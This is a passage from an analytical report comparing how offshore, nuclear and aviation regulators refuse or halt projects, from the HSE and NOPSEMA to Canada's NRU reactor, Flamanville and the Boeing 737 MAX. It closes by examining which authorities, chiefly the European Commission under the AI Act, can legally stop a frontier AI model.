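The Offshore Major Accident Regulator now works to a fixed timetable. If a case for a new production platform passes the initial review, specialists receive written instructions that limit what they examine. They don't need to reassess information the regulator has already accepted. They can raise issues from day 16 after submission, but two managers must approve each issue note. The operator has until day 104 to answer. Between days 85 and 120, the assessment manager checks progress and considers whether to postpone the decision, which is otherwise due by day 180.

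Drilling rigs and other non-production installations go through the same steps in 90 days. The Offshore Major Accident Regulator needs the operator's agreement to postpone a decision, so it can't extend its own deadline indefinitely. An operator will usually agree, because the regulator would otherwise decide on an unfinished case.

The procedure that HSE described in 1995 made a formal refusal a last resort. HSE promised not to reject a case until the operator had a chance to resolve the problem. If HSE still couldn't accept the case, it would send the operator a written notice with its reasons and invite the operator to discuss the next steps with the offshore division's director of operations. The operator could then ask the members of HSE's governing body to review the decision. HSE had agreed this procedure with three trade associations before it assessed any cases.

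HSE also sets a limited standard for acceptance. Its guidance to staff, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, describes acceptance as a matter of professional judgement that "does not mean that the installation is safe". The case must contain the required information and a reasoned argument for health and safety. Inspectors can reach a decision more easily because they don't have to certify the platform itself, but the public also learns less from an acceptance than it may seem to.

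### What Britain's early figures show

By the end of March 1995, HSE had formally accepted 89 of the 92 cases it had finished assessing. Two of the other three didn't legally need acceptance, and HSE attributed the third to paperwork. No dispute over a refusal had reached HSE's governing body.

HSE had meanwhile issued 588 notes about problems that would or might prevent acceptance. Thirteen were in the most serious category, which operators had to resolve before HSE could accept the case, and they had resolved twelve. HSE reviewed the responses for a limited number of cases and found that about 10% of the notes led to real safety improvements, such as engineering changes, 45% to a clearer argument, and 45% only to extra information. If that sample was typical, the 588 notes led to about 60 real improvements.

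Some of the improvements were substantial. The operator of one floating platform replaced six mooring lines after HSE raised the possibility of a catastrophic mooring failure. Another operator committed to modifying or replacing a riser, a pipe that carries oil or gas up to the platform. HSE estimated that the major changes cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each.

In one case, HSE objected that the owner of a drilling rig hadn't shown that the risks to the people on board were tolerable and wasn't committed to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. HSE's tables record no refusal in this case, although HSE had kept a rig it considered inadequate out of British waters.

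The regime also seems to have reduced risk, though HSE's evidence for this is weak. HSE compared the risk at thirteen installations before and after planned safety work, using estimates from the operators and their contractors. Expected deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19, but three older platforms accounted for most of the change. HSE also acknowledged that some of the work would have happened without the regulations.

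HSE had less influence over new platforms than it wanted. It had received thirteen safety cases for designs, some too late for its comments to significantly affect the project. Early cases gave HSE little to assess because the details emerged as the design progressed, so detailed cases usually came late. HSE took no enforcement action over late cases during the transition.

These figures are old, and HSE doesn't appear to publish a current first-time acceptance rate or a regular count of formal refusals. Its yearly bulletin, most recently the *Annual offshore statistics and regulatory activity report 2024* (2026), covers accidents, dangerous occurrences and enforcement.

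### Australia's refusals in numbers

Australia publishes much better figures. The National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA) must accept an operator's safety case before work can begin, and it reports the outcomes every quarter. NOPSEMA says it finished assessing 14 new safety cases in 2025 and accepted 86% of them. It also assessed 99 revisions of existing cases and accepted 82%. Those rates mean it turned down 2 new cases and 18 revisions.

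The number of refusals in the table below is the number of assessments NOPSEMA completed minus the number of cases it accepted. The figures for acceptances, and for completed assessments up to 2024, come from NOPSEMA's *Australia's Offshore Energy Industry Performance Report 2025*.

| Year | Assessments completed | Accepted | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 67 | 56 | 11 (16%) |
| 2022 | 78 | 62 | 16 (21%) |
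| 2023 | 114 | 95 | 19 (17%) |
| 2024 | 91 | 73 | 18 (20%) |
| 2025 | 113 | 93 | 20 (18%) |

Over the five years, NOPSEMA turned down 84 of 463 cases, or 18%. The performance report counts 94 revisions for 2025 rather than 99, which would lower the rate to 17%. Neither rate includes cases that the operator withdrew, so the number that failed in some way may be higher.

The rate is steady, which suggests that NOPSEMA routinely refuses inadequate cases. But most of the refusals probably hurt the operator much less than a nuclear refusal would. In 2025, eighteen of the twenty refusals were for revisions to cases NOPSEMA had already accepted. An operator that wanted to add equipment or change a procedure had to wait, but could often keep working under the old case. The statistics don't show how many of the refused cases NOPSEMA later accepted.

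As well as a safety case, an operator needs an environment plan, which covers a project's effects on the sea and the people who use it. NOPSEMA accepted all 30 of the environment plans it finished assessing in 2025. It can return a plan several times within one assessment, so this record doesn't mean that it is lenient about the environment. The difference between 18% and zero may largely reflect where failed attempts are recorded in each procedure.

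A single refusal in the statistics can follow a long assessment. NOPSEMA assessed the plan for a seismic survey called Regia for nearly twenty months and sent it back twice before refusing it. The survey company, CGG, published the plan for comment in January 2024, and NOPSEMA began its assessment that June. NOPSEMA asked for more information in August and sent the plan back in February 2025 and again in June, according to NOPSEMA (2026). CGG submitted its last version in December. NOPSEMA refused it on 11 February 2026 because the official in charge was not reasonably satisfied that it met all the legal criteria, according to NOPSEMA's *Refusal of Regia MSS Environment Plan* (2026). NOPSEMA's *Quarterly Data Tables* (2026) show that it accepted one of two exploration plans that quarter, so Regia was presumably the other.

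Australian courts can also overturn an acceptance. In 2023 a judge cancelled NOPSEMA's approval of a seismic survey for Woodside, the country's largest independent oil and gas producer. The approval had required Woodside to consult certain people, including Raelene Cooper, the Indigenous woman who brought the case. The judge held that NOPSEMA had no power to accept the plan before that consultation, according to Offshore Engineer's *Woodside Needs New Seismic Approval for Scarborough Gas Project*. Cases like Cooper's counter the pressure towards acceptance that a regulator faces from company appeals.

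NOPSEMA rarely stops work already under way. Between 2016 and 2025 it carried out 886 safety inspections and issued 12 safety prohibition notices. It gave notice only three times that it intended to withdraw its acceptance of a safety case.

### BP in the Great Australian Bight

BP wanted to drill for oil in the Great Australian Bight, a deep and stormy area off the country's southern coast. It submitted an environment plan in October 2015, five years after its Deepwater Horizon disaster. NOPSEMA returned the plan in November because it didn't meet the requirements. BP submitted a new version in March 2016, and NOPSEMA returned that in May. BP then split the project into smaller parts and tried again, and in September NOPSEMA asked for more information.

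BP dropped the project on 11 October 2016, saying that it could no longer compete with the company's other investments and that the regulatory process wasn't the reason. This is plausible, as oil was selling for about half its 2014 price. Opponents credited public pressure and a demanding regulator. A year of delay made the project less attractive, but outsiders can't tell whether BP would have drilled if NOPSEMA had accepted the first plan.

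The Norwegian company Equinor took over part of the project and submitted its own plan in 2019. NOPSEMA sent this back for changes too, but accepted it that December, which suggests that the regulator was not simply determined to prevent drilling. Two months later Equinor also abandoned the project, citing commercial reasons.

### The order that kept Prelude shut

Shell produces and liquefies natural gas on Prelude, a floating plant almost half a kilometre long off north-western Australia. On 2 December 2021 an electrical fault led to a complete loss of power. The failure affected emergency systems, communications and ventilation, and the crew struggled for days to restore a reliable supply.

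NOPSEMA inspected the plant and concluded that Shell didn't understand the risks of its power system well enough. On 23 December it ordered Shell not to resume production until it showed that the plant could safely recover power and essential services after another failure. Shell had an accepted safety case, but the power loss had cast doubt on whether the plant could do what the case required. Prelude began shipping gas again in April 2022, about four months after the failure.

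This order was expensive. Shell designed Prelude to produce 3.6 million tonnes of liquefied gas a year, so at full capacity it would have produced nearly 1.3 million tonnes during the shutdown, worth about $1.3 billion at an assumed price of $1,000 a tonne. The actual loss was probably smaller, because Prelude had often run below capacity and Shell needed part of the time for repairs anyway.

NOPSEMA didn't let Shell restart Prelude early, even though gas was unusually scarce and expensive that winter and Russia invaded Ukraine during the shutdown. Keeping Prelude shut was probably easier because it produced gas for export, and Australia had several other export plants and didn't depend on this one for its own supply.

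### What happened to the Northern Endeavour

The Northern Endeavour was a floating oil production vessel in the Timor Sea, about 550 kilometres north-west of Darwin. Woodside sold it in 2016 to Northern Oil and Gas Australia, a small company with no other producing field. In July 2019, after an inspection found serious corrosion, NOPSEMA issued a prohibition notice that stopped production.

The owner then had no oil income but still had to pay for the vessel's crew, repairs and upkeep. The company went into administration in September 2019 and liquidation in February 2020. The Australian government took over the vessel, paid contractors to keep it safe, and later began to remove it and seal the wells. It imposed a temporary levy on offshore oil and gas producers to recover the cost.

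No one overrode NOPSEMA, and the vessel never produced oil again. But the order, which was meant to protect the workers on one ageing vessel, left the state with a large clean-up bill. The earlier decision to let a company with so little money take over an old oil field was partly to blame. In 2021 Parliament changed the law so that the government could require former owners to pay for a clean-up if the current owner fails. A regulator that expects the owner to collapse has a reason to hesitate, even if its inspectors are certain the work is dangerous.

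### Norway's unused powers

Norway doesn't use the British safety case system, but operators need the regulator's consent for major steps such as starting production. The regulator, then called the Petroleum Safety Authority, could also issue binding orders, impose fines and halt operations. It preferred to rely on dialogue and on the companies' own responsibility for safety.

In January 2019 Norway's Auditor General criticised this approach. The auditors studied several cases in detail and found that the authority's supervision had limited effect on how some companies managed safety. The authority often didn't check whether a company had fixed the faults inspectors had found, and it was slow to use stronger measures when the company had not. One of the cases was Goliat, an Arctic oil platform run by the Italian company Eni. The authority let production start there in 2016 despite known problems,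 and serious electrical safety faults were still unresolved the following year.

The audit is useful evidence because the auditors could read the correspondence between the authority and the companies. It doesn't show that dialogue never works, because Norway has a good offshore safety record by international standards and the auditors chose cases in which there had been trouble. In those cases, though, the authority knew about the faults and had the legal power to act but not the will.

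### The United States before and after Deepwater Horizon

Until 2010 the Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior, sold offshore drilling rights, collected billions of dollars a year in oil and gas revenue, and regulated the safety of the same wells. Drillers needed its permission for each well and for significant changes to their plans, so it had the legal power to refuse. But it depended heavily on the industry's expertise and had too few trained staff to question what companies proposed.

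The Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on 20 April 2010, killing eleven workers. Four days earlier, BP had asked the agency to approve its procedure for sealing the well before the rig moved on, and the agency did so the same day. Investigators later listed the procedure among the decisions that increased the risk of a blowout. The agency had also approved a regional spill plan in which BP listed walruses among the wildlife to protect. No walruses live in the Gulf, so a careful reviewer would have questioned the entry.

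The government had approved almost everything before the disaster, but in late May it suspended new deepwater drilling for six months, which halted work on 33 rigs. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied vessels to the rigs, sued. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the suspension because the government hadn't explained why the failure of one rig justified stopping all the others. The report used to justify the suspension also wrongly implied that a group of outside engineers had endorsed it.

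The Interior Department issued a new suspension in July, with fuller reasons, and lifted it in October. But it did not approve a deepwater well of the kind it had suspended until the end of February 2011, because companies first had to satisfy new safety rules and show that they could contain a blowout. Feldman had blocked the general ban within a month. The industry found it much harder to overcome the lack of individual permits, although Feldman later pressed the department to decide on delayed applications. The government's legal position was weaker when it tried to stop every company at once than when each company had to show that its own well was safe.

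### How this compares with the nuclear record

Offshore and nuclear regulators mostly say no by sending a case back or withholding permission while the company improves it. Final refusals that end a project are rare, because the company can usually supply what is missing or withdraws first. The main difference is that NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore regulator, formally rejects cases every few weeks, while a nuclear regulator may go a decade without doing so. NOPSEMA handles around a hundred cases a year, most of them about changes to existing facilities, so a single rejection is a minor event for both sides. A nuclear regulator sees few applications, each with years of work and often billions of dollars behind it. Orders to stop an operating facility are uncommon in both industries, but Prelude shows that a regulator can keep a very valuable plant shut when it can point to a specific failure.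 The weakest regulators were Britain's Department of Energy before Piper Alpha, the Minerals Management Service, and Japan's nuclear regulators before Fukushima. Each of them promoted the industry or earned money from it, or belonged to a body that did, and each country changed this only after a disaster.

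## What happens when a regulator refuses a national champion?

Most nuclear and offshore refusals have involved plants the country could manage without. Refusing is harder when the state owns the company, or when the company is the main source of something people need. In 2007 Canada's Parliament restarted a reactor over its regulator's objections, and the government then dismissed the regulator's president. The French regulator made state-controlled EDF repair defective welds before starting its newest reactor, and that decision stood. The American aviation regulator grounded Boeing's 737 MAX later than its foreign counterparts did, but then stood by its decision. The American nuclear regulator has faced a different kind of pressure since 2025, when the president set deadlines for it and dismissed one of its members.

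### How Canada restarted a reactor by law

The National Research Universal reactor (NRU) at Chalk River, Ontario, started up in 1957. It belonged to Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, and made more than half of the world's medical isotopes, radioactive materials doctors use mainly to diagnose heart disease and cancer. Hospitals can't stockpile the most important one, molybdenum-99, because it has a half-life of 66 hours and only about a sixth of a batch is left after a week.

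NRU needed pumps to remove heat from the reactor. Some reactors can cool without them because hot water rises and cooler water takes its place, but NRU's heat exchangers sat lower than the reactor vessel, according to Nuclear Engineering International. AECL had therefore agreed to connect two of the eight main pumps to an emergency power supply that could survive an earthquake. In December 2005, AECL told the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) in writing that all seven of its planned safety upgrades, including the emergency supply, were fully operational. The CNSC relied on this when it renewed the reactor's licence in 2006.

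AECL shut the reactor for routine maintenance in November 2007, and CNSC staff found that neither pump was connected. Talisman International, a consultancy that later reviewed the affair for both organisations, reports that the staff advised AECL not to restart. AECL extended the shutdown itself, so the CNSC never issued a formal order, but it had in effect refused permission to restart. AECL's chief nuclear officer, Brian McGee, told MPs that he would have faced a charge of violating the licence if he had restarted the reactor, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca (2007).

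On 27 November AECL proposed restarting the reactor with one pump connected. The CNSC replied that this would require a licence amendment, a hearing and an adequate safety case. AECL dropped the idea on 2 December and revived it on 7 December, when isotopes were running short. The next day Gary Lunn, the natural resources minister, asked the CNSC's president, Linda Keen, to hold a hearing immediately. Keen said she could hold one quickly once AECL applied. On 9 December AECL promised to send the required information by the 13th.

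On 10 December the cabinet prepared a directive requiring the CNSC to take into account the health of patients who depended on isotopes. The CNSC received it at 11 a.m. the next day, and that afternoon the government introduced a bill to restart the reactor. The bill became law on 12 December, a day before AECL had promised to finish its paperwork. The law allowed AECL to run the reactor for 120 days regardless of its licence conditions on the pumps' emergency power. This chronology comes from the Federal Court's *Reasons for Judgment and Judgment* (2009), its ruling in a case Keen later brought.

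AECL connected one pump on 14 December, restarted the reactor two days later and connected the other pump on 1 February 2008. The law therefore added up to seven weeks of production, or less if the CNSC would have approved the one-pump plan after a quick hearing. *Canadian Regulators Resume Full Oversight Of Research Reactor* (Dalton, 2008) reports that the CNSC regained full control on 11 April.

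### The case for and against Linda Keen

The government removed Keen as president on 15 January 2008 and replaced her with Michael Binder, a senior civil servant (Physics World, *Canada replaces nuclear-safety chief*, 2008). Lunn defended the decision the next day before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Natural Resources (*Evidence*, 2008). He said that lives had been at stake and that the CNSC's duty to protect health covered patients as well as the reactor's neighbours. He also said two outside experts had advised him that NRU would be safer with one pump connected than it had ever been. He thought Keen, as chief executive, should have organised a hearing urgently instead of waiting for AECL to perfect its application.

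The reactor shutdown put patients at risk. Karen Gulenchyn, who ran nuclear medicine at two Canadian hospitals and advised the health minister, described the danger in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #13 for Natural Resources*. She and her colleagues estimated that about 10% of the postponed examinations could result in serious harm, another 50% could mean delayed treatment or unnecessary suffering, and the remaining 40% could safely wait. If the reactor had stayed shut, she expected the shortages to become unmanageable within a week.

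Keen replied that the CNSC was a court-like tribunal and could act only within the powers Parliament had given it. On 11 December she told the House of Commons, in a speech reproduced on openparliament.ca, that the CNSC had received neither a licence request nor a safety case. Lunn said AECL had sent a safety case on 7 December and that Keen had called it deficient. The Talisman review found that AECL had submitted a safety case and a formal request, and that the staff needed more time to review them. So the two sides were partly arguing about whether an incomplete submission counted.

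Keen later told MPs that without the pump connections, the chance of damage to the reactor's fuel was one in 1,000, against an international standard of one in a million. AECL (2008) replied that one in 1,000 was the assumed yearly chance of a severe earthquake, and that fuel would fail only if the grid, the diesel generators and the batteries all failed as well and the operators then did nothing for about an hour. Waddington (2008), in *Never a real nuclear danger*, objected that Keen had applied a standard meant for the next generation of reactors. AECL had an obvious interest in disputing Keen's figure, but even if she was right, running for 120 days with neither pump connected would carry a risk of about one in 3,000, and AECL was connecting one of them. The CNSC's own witness in the Commons agreed that one pump was safer than none, though less safe than two, according to openparliament.ca.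 The government had the better argument about whether to run the reactor that winter.

The CNSC had also weakened its own position. According to Talisman International's *Atomic Energy of Canada Limited National Research Universal Reactor Safety System Upgrades*, the licence didn't specify which upgrades it required. AECL had committed to connecting the pumps, but this wasn't a specific licence condition. Some CNSC staff knew the pumps weren't connected and didn't alert their managers. When the managers objected, they said the reactor was outside its "licensing basis", a term the CNSC had never defined in its guidance. The CNSC also had no procedure for deciding whether a reactor outside its licensing basis could safely keep running for a while.

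The dismissal is harder to defend. AECL had told its regulator that the work was complete when it wasn't, and it was years late with the two reactors that should have replaced NRU. Lunn was judging a dispute between two bodies that answered to him, AECL and the CNSC. Canada's Auditor General, Sheila Fraser, told a House of Commons committee that Parliament could properly decide on compromises of this kind. That is a good defence of the law, which MPs passed openly and limited to a few months, but it doesn't justify punishing the official who had applied the previous rules. Any later CNSC president would know that a similar refusal might lead to dismissal.

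Keen sued. As a member of the CNSC she served "during good behaviour", so the government needed cause to remove her, but as its president she served "at pleasure", without that protection. In April 2009, after she had resigned from the CNSC altogether, Justice Roger Hughes ruled that the government could end her presidency if it gave her notice and a chance to respond, and that it had done so. He added that if the presidency had carried the stronger protection, the government's treatment of her would have been clearly unfair. He did not rule on whether she had been right about the reactor.

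A month after the ruling, NRU leaked and was shut for fifteen months. Legislation could not fix the leak, so hospitals got through by rationing isotopes, buying from other reactors and using different tests. They had learned from the 2007 shortage, so this doesn't prove they could have coped then, but it suggests that the world depended on NRU partly because nobody had prepared to do without it.

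### Why France accepted a reactor vessel but refused the welds

EDF began building the Flamanville 3 nuclear reactor in Normandy in 2007 and planned to open it in 2012. It was France's first EPR, a design EDF hoped to sell around the world. The state owned more than four-fifths of EDF at the time and has since bought the rest. EDF could not load fuel without permission from the nuclear safety authority, ASN. Five commissioners ran ASN on non-renewable six-year terms, and the government could not dismiss them over a decision it disliked.

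In April 2015 ASN revealed that the bottom and lid of the reactor vessel did not meet a required technical standard. The steel contained too much carbon in places, which lets cracks spread more easily. The vessel holds the nuclear fuel under high pressure, and the plant has no backup that could cope if it burst. EDF had already installed the vessel, so replacing all of it would have meant taking apart much of the reactor.

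The manufacturer, Areva, cut up and tested similar pieces of steel. In October 2017 ASN concluded that the steel was still tough enough. EDF could check the bottom of the vessel for cracks while the reactor was in service, but no one had shown that it could do the same for the lid. ASN therefore accepted the vessel on condition that EDF replaced the lid by the end of 2024. Laponche (2018), in *Commentaire sur le projet de décision de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire*, blamed the flaw on about ten years of technical errors and concealment by Areva and EDF, and in a longer version called for ASN to cancel the decision.

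In 2023, ASN relaxed its condition that EDF replace the reactor's lid by the end of 2024, and let EDF keep it until the first long maintenance shutdown. Construction ran so late that the reactor had barely started by the original deadline. The extension was reasonable because a lid hardly ages on an idle reactor. But it also spared EDF an extra shutdown, even though EDF had missed the deadline through its own delays.

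The welds were in the pipes that carry steam from the reactor towards the turbine. EDF had promised to build these pipes to such a high standard that a break would be extremely unlikely, instead of designing the plant to withstand one. This approach is known as "break preclusion". Many of the welds turned out to be below that standard, and in 2018 EDF agreed to redo 53 of them. According to World Nuclear News' *Weld repairs to delay Flamanville EPR start-up*, 33 had quality deficiencies and the other 20 had no defects.

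EDF hoped to leave another eight welds unrepaired, which were hard to reach between the two walls of the reactor building. ASN's *Deviations on the Flamanville EPR steam lines* records that ASN warned EDF in October 2018 that this might not succeed and asked it to start preparing for repairs. On 7 June 2019 EDF asked whether it could start the reactor first and repair the eight welds in 2024. ASN refused twelve days later.

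ASN had two reasons for refusing to let EDF start the reactor before repairing the welds. First, EDF's case for running the reactor before the repairs relied mainly on the pipes being extremely unlikely to break. That claim depended on the quality of the welds, and ASN's *Écarts affectant les soudures des tuyauteries principales d'évacuation de la vapeur* concluded that the faults had removed the basis for it. Second, EDF had confirmed that it could repair the welds before start-up, by the end of 2022. In its letter, ASN (2019) told EDF that it would have to justify postponing the repairs when it could make them before start-up.

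The two decisions differed mostly because Areva had measured the toughness of the vessel's steel, which gave ASN evidence of safety that didn't depend on the forging having gone to plan. EDF had no equivalent evidence for the welds. Critics can point out that ASN also accepted the part that was nearly impossible to replace and refused the part that EDF knew how to repair. If the tests on the vessel had gone badly, ASN would have had to either abandon the project or lower its standard, and we can't know which it would have chosen.

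The refusal was expensive. It delayed the reactor by another two or three years, according to Gulf Today's *EDF faces cost overruns, delays* (2019). EDF had planned to load fuel at the end of 2019. That October it raised its construction cost estimate by €1.5 billion, to €12.4 billion. It finally loaded fuel in May 2024 and connected the reactor to the grid that December, twelve years later than first planned. France's national auditors have put the total cost, including financing, at nearly €24 billion. Most of the overrun had other causes. A report published by the Assemblée nationale also found that EDF and the other parties had taken surprisingly long to deal with the faults, which came to light in 2015.

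The government let the decision stand. The economy minister ordered an inquiry into how EDF had managed the project, which put the blame on the company rather than ASN. France could also wait for the electricity, since the reactor would have produced about 10.5 terawatt-hours a year at an assumed 75% of full output, roughly 2% of the country's supply. The electricity became more valuable in 2022, when corrosion had shut many of EDF's other reactors, but by then the repairs were well under way and reversing the decision would have gained little.

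### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing is the only American manufacturer of large airliners and one of the country's biggest exporters. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each of its designs, but it authorises Boeing employees to do much of the work on its behalf. By the time the FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, it had delegated most of the certification plans to them. Delegation makes sense because the FAA has far fewer engineers than Boeing, and Boeing's know the aircraft best. But Boeing pays these employees, and the FAA can lose track of what it has delegated.

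The FAA lost track of MCAS, software on Boeing's 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor indicated that it was too high. During development, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful as it had first told the FAA. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they didn't.

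In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a correction there could be about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after that, while the FAA still said it had no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths.

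After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA had the legal power to ground the aircraft, and its analysts had told it the risk was serious. It chose to wait for evidence that the aircraft was unsafe. A regulator reviewing a safety case is supposed to presume that a system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, and the two crashes should have made the FAA doubt its earlier approval even before it knew what had caused the second.

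The FAA was much firmer once it had grounded the aircraft. In December 2019 its head, Steve Dickson, told Boeing that its timetable for a return to service was unrealistic. The grounding lasted twenty months and cost Boeing about $20 billion. No one overrode the FAA, although Boeing is far more important to the American economy than NRU was to Canada's. Airlines could keep older aircraft in service, and from March 2020 the pandemic left them with more aircraft than they needed. Foreign regulators had also banned the 737 MAX, so an early return in the United States would have reopened only part of Boeing's market.

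The FAA restricted Boeing again after a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024 because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it. FLYING's *Boeing Allowed to Increase 737 Max Production* reports that the FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month and increased its inspections. The cap was a partial refusal, since Boeing could keep building the aircraft but couldn't raise production until the FAA was satisfied with its factories.

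The FAA's cap on 737 Max production was less severe than it appeared. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (2025), Boeing reached the cap only in the second quarter of 2025. For more than a year, its own quality problems and a strike had kept production below the limit. Yamat and Funk (2025) report that the FAA raised the cap to 42 aircraft a month in October 2025, after extensive reviews of the production lines. If Boeing could have built 42 a month from the start of July, the cap delayed only about fourteen aircraft.

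The FAA has also returned some of the work it had taken back from Boeing. After the two crashes it stopped Boeing employees from issuing the certificate that declares each new 737 MAX fit to fly, and it later did the same for the larger 787. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks, which gave FAA inspectors a way to compare Boeing's judgement with their own. On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue the certificates for every new aircraft of both types, citing eight months of data on production quality.

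### The reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Canadian Parliament overrode one decision, but the American president has tried to change how the NRC makes all of its decisions. On 23 May 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order that gave the NRC at most eighteen months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one could keep running. The order also required the agency to rewrite its regulations, reconsider its radiation limits and weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. One aim of the order was to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050.

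Reformers argue that the NRC's caution has done harm. According to the order, between 1954 and 1978 the country approved 133 reactors that were later completed, but only two of those approved since have entered commercial operation. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so a slow review costs them more. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says its first application for design approval took over $500 million and two million hours of work. In the reformers' view, people blame a regulator for an accident but not for the pollution from coal plants that stay open when nobody builds a reactor.

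A one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. If it replaced coal power that caused ten deaths per terawatt-hour, an assumed figure, each year of delay would lead to about 80 deaths. Delay would cause far fewer deaths if the reactor replaced gas, and none if the company would never have built it anyway. Many earlier American projects failed for commercial reasons. NuScale got its approval, but its first project collapsed in 2023 because the expected price of its electricity had risen. The reformers' argument about the harm from delay is sound, but they tend to blame the NRC for too many of the reactors that were never built.

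Congress had accepted part of this argument in 2024, when large majorities of both parties passed a law telling the NRC to license reactors more efficiently. A regulator can meet deadlines and still review strictly if it refuses applications that aren't ready. The order allows extra time when the applicant is at fault, and it doesn't grant a licence automatically when the NRC is late. If commissioners feel free to refuse, a firm deadline could produce more formal refusals like Oklo's, since the NRC would have less room to keep a weak application open for years.

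In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a Democrat who had chaired it under Biden. By law, a president may remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson said Trump had given no cause. The White House said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". The following month, journalists reported that an official from the government's cost-cutting team had told the NRC to "rubber stamp" reactors that the energy or defence departments had already tested.

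The NRC has since approved reactors quickly. It approved a larger NuScale design six days after the order, and in July 2025 it cleared the closed Palisades plant in Michigan to return to service. In December its staff finished the safety review of a reactor that TerraPower is building in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months instead of the originally planned 27, and the commissioners then granted a construction permit. All three reviews had begun before the order, and an applicant with a good submission deserves a fast decision, so these approvals don't show that the NRC has lowered its standards. They also don't show that it would still refuse a project the White House wanted.

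### What protected the refusals that stood

| Decision | Legal power | Knowledge | Will | Did it stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRU, 2007 | Yes | Partly, as the licence was unclear | Yes | No |
| Flamanville welds, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 737 MAX after the first crash | Yes | Partly, as the FAA had misjudged MCAS | No | No refusal |
| 737 MAX grounding, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but late | Yes, for 20 months |
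| 737 MAX production cap, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the FAA raised it |
| NRC since May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | Untested |

The clearest difference between NRU and the refusals that stood is how soon a refusal would harm other people. NRU's isotopes decay within days, and postponed tests were already putting patients at risk. France could buy or generate other electricity, airlines could fly other aircraft, and Australia had other gas plants while its regulator kept Prelude shut. Four cases can't prove a rule, but a company's size seems to matter less than whether its customers can wait. Canada's Parliament overrode AECL's regulator even though AECL was much smaller than EDF or Boeing.

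It also helped to have a specific technical reason for refusing. ASN could explain in a sentence why EDF's argument failed, and EDF had already admitted that it could do the repair. The FAA could point to two crashes and later to missing bolts. The CNSC had a real safety concern, but its refusal looked like a dispute over paperwork because it had let NRU run without the connections for fifty years and its own staff agreed that one pump would be an improvement. A regulator will find it hard to reject a fault it has accepted for years, particularly when the operator offers to repair half of it.

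Legal independence is harder to assess. ASN's commissioners had strong protection, but the government never tried to remove them, so the welds decision didn't test it. Keen was protected as a member of the CNSC but not as its president, so the government removed her as president. Hanson's protection covered his whole post, but Trump dismissed him anyway. At best, these protections make punishing a regulator slower and more embarrassing, and none of them could have stopped a legislature from passing a law like Canada's.

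A public record makes overturning a refusal even more embarrassing. ASN published its letter to EDF and its technical reasons, so a minister who wanted to reverse the decision would have had to answer them. Canada's record was also unusually open, and although the refusal was still overturned, Talisman, the court and the public could see who had decided what, and the government had to argue for the restart in Parliament. Pressure on the NRC may leave much less to examine. If commissioners fear dismissal and staff have a deadline to meet, they may accept a doubtful reactor, so there would be no refusal to overturn.

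## Who can legally stop a frontier AI model today?

Nearly every regulator in the previous sections had the legal power to refuse, even when it lacked the will to use it. Regulators mostly lack that power over frontier AI. As of December 2026, none of the European Union, the United States, Britain and China requires a developer to have a safety case accepted by a regulator before releasing a model.

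The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but developers don't need its approval before release. The American government has no licensing law, although in June 2026 OpenAI limited a release at its request. British regulators can't block a release. China requires public AI services to register before launch, but the tests mainly concern forbidden content.

### What the European Commission can do

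The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which covers today's frontier models. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

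The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally starts by asking the provider for documents under the European Commission's *Article 91*. If the response doesn't show whether the provider is complying, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* says the office must first consult a board of the member states and may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before demanding access.

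*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request a model's source code, its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves) and every level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging so the company can't track what evaluators do. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking their ties to the provider over at least the previous year. These powers could remove much of the developer's knowledge advantage if the Commission has enough staff to use them. Before they took effect, 40 of the 140 staff at the Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

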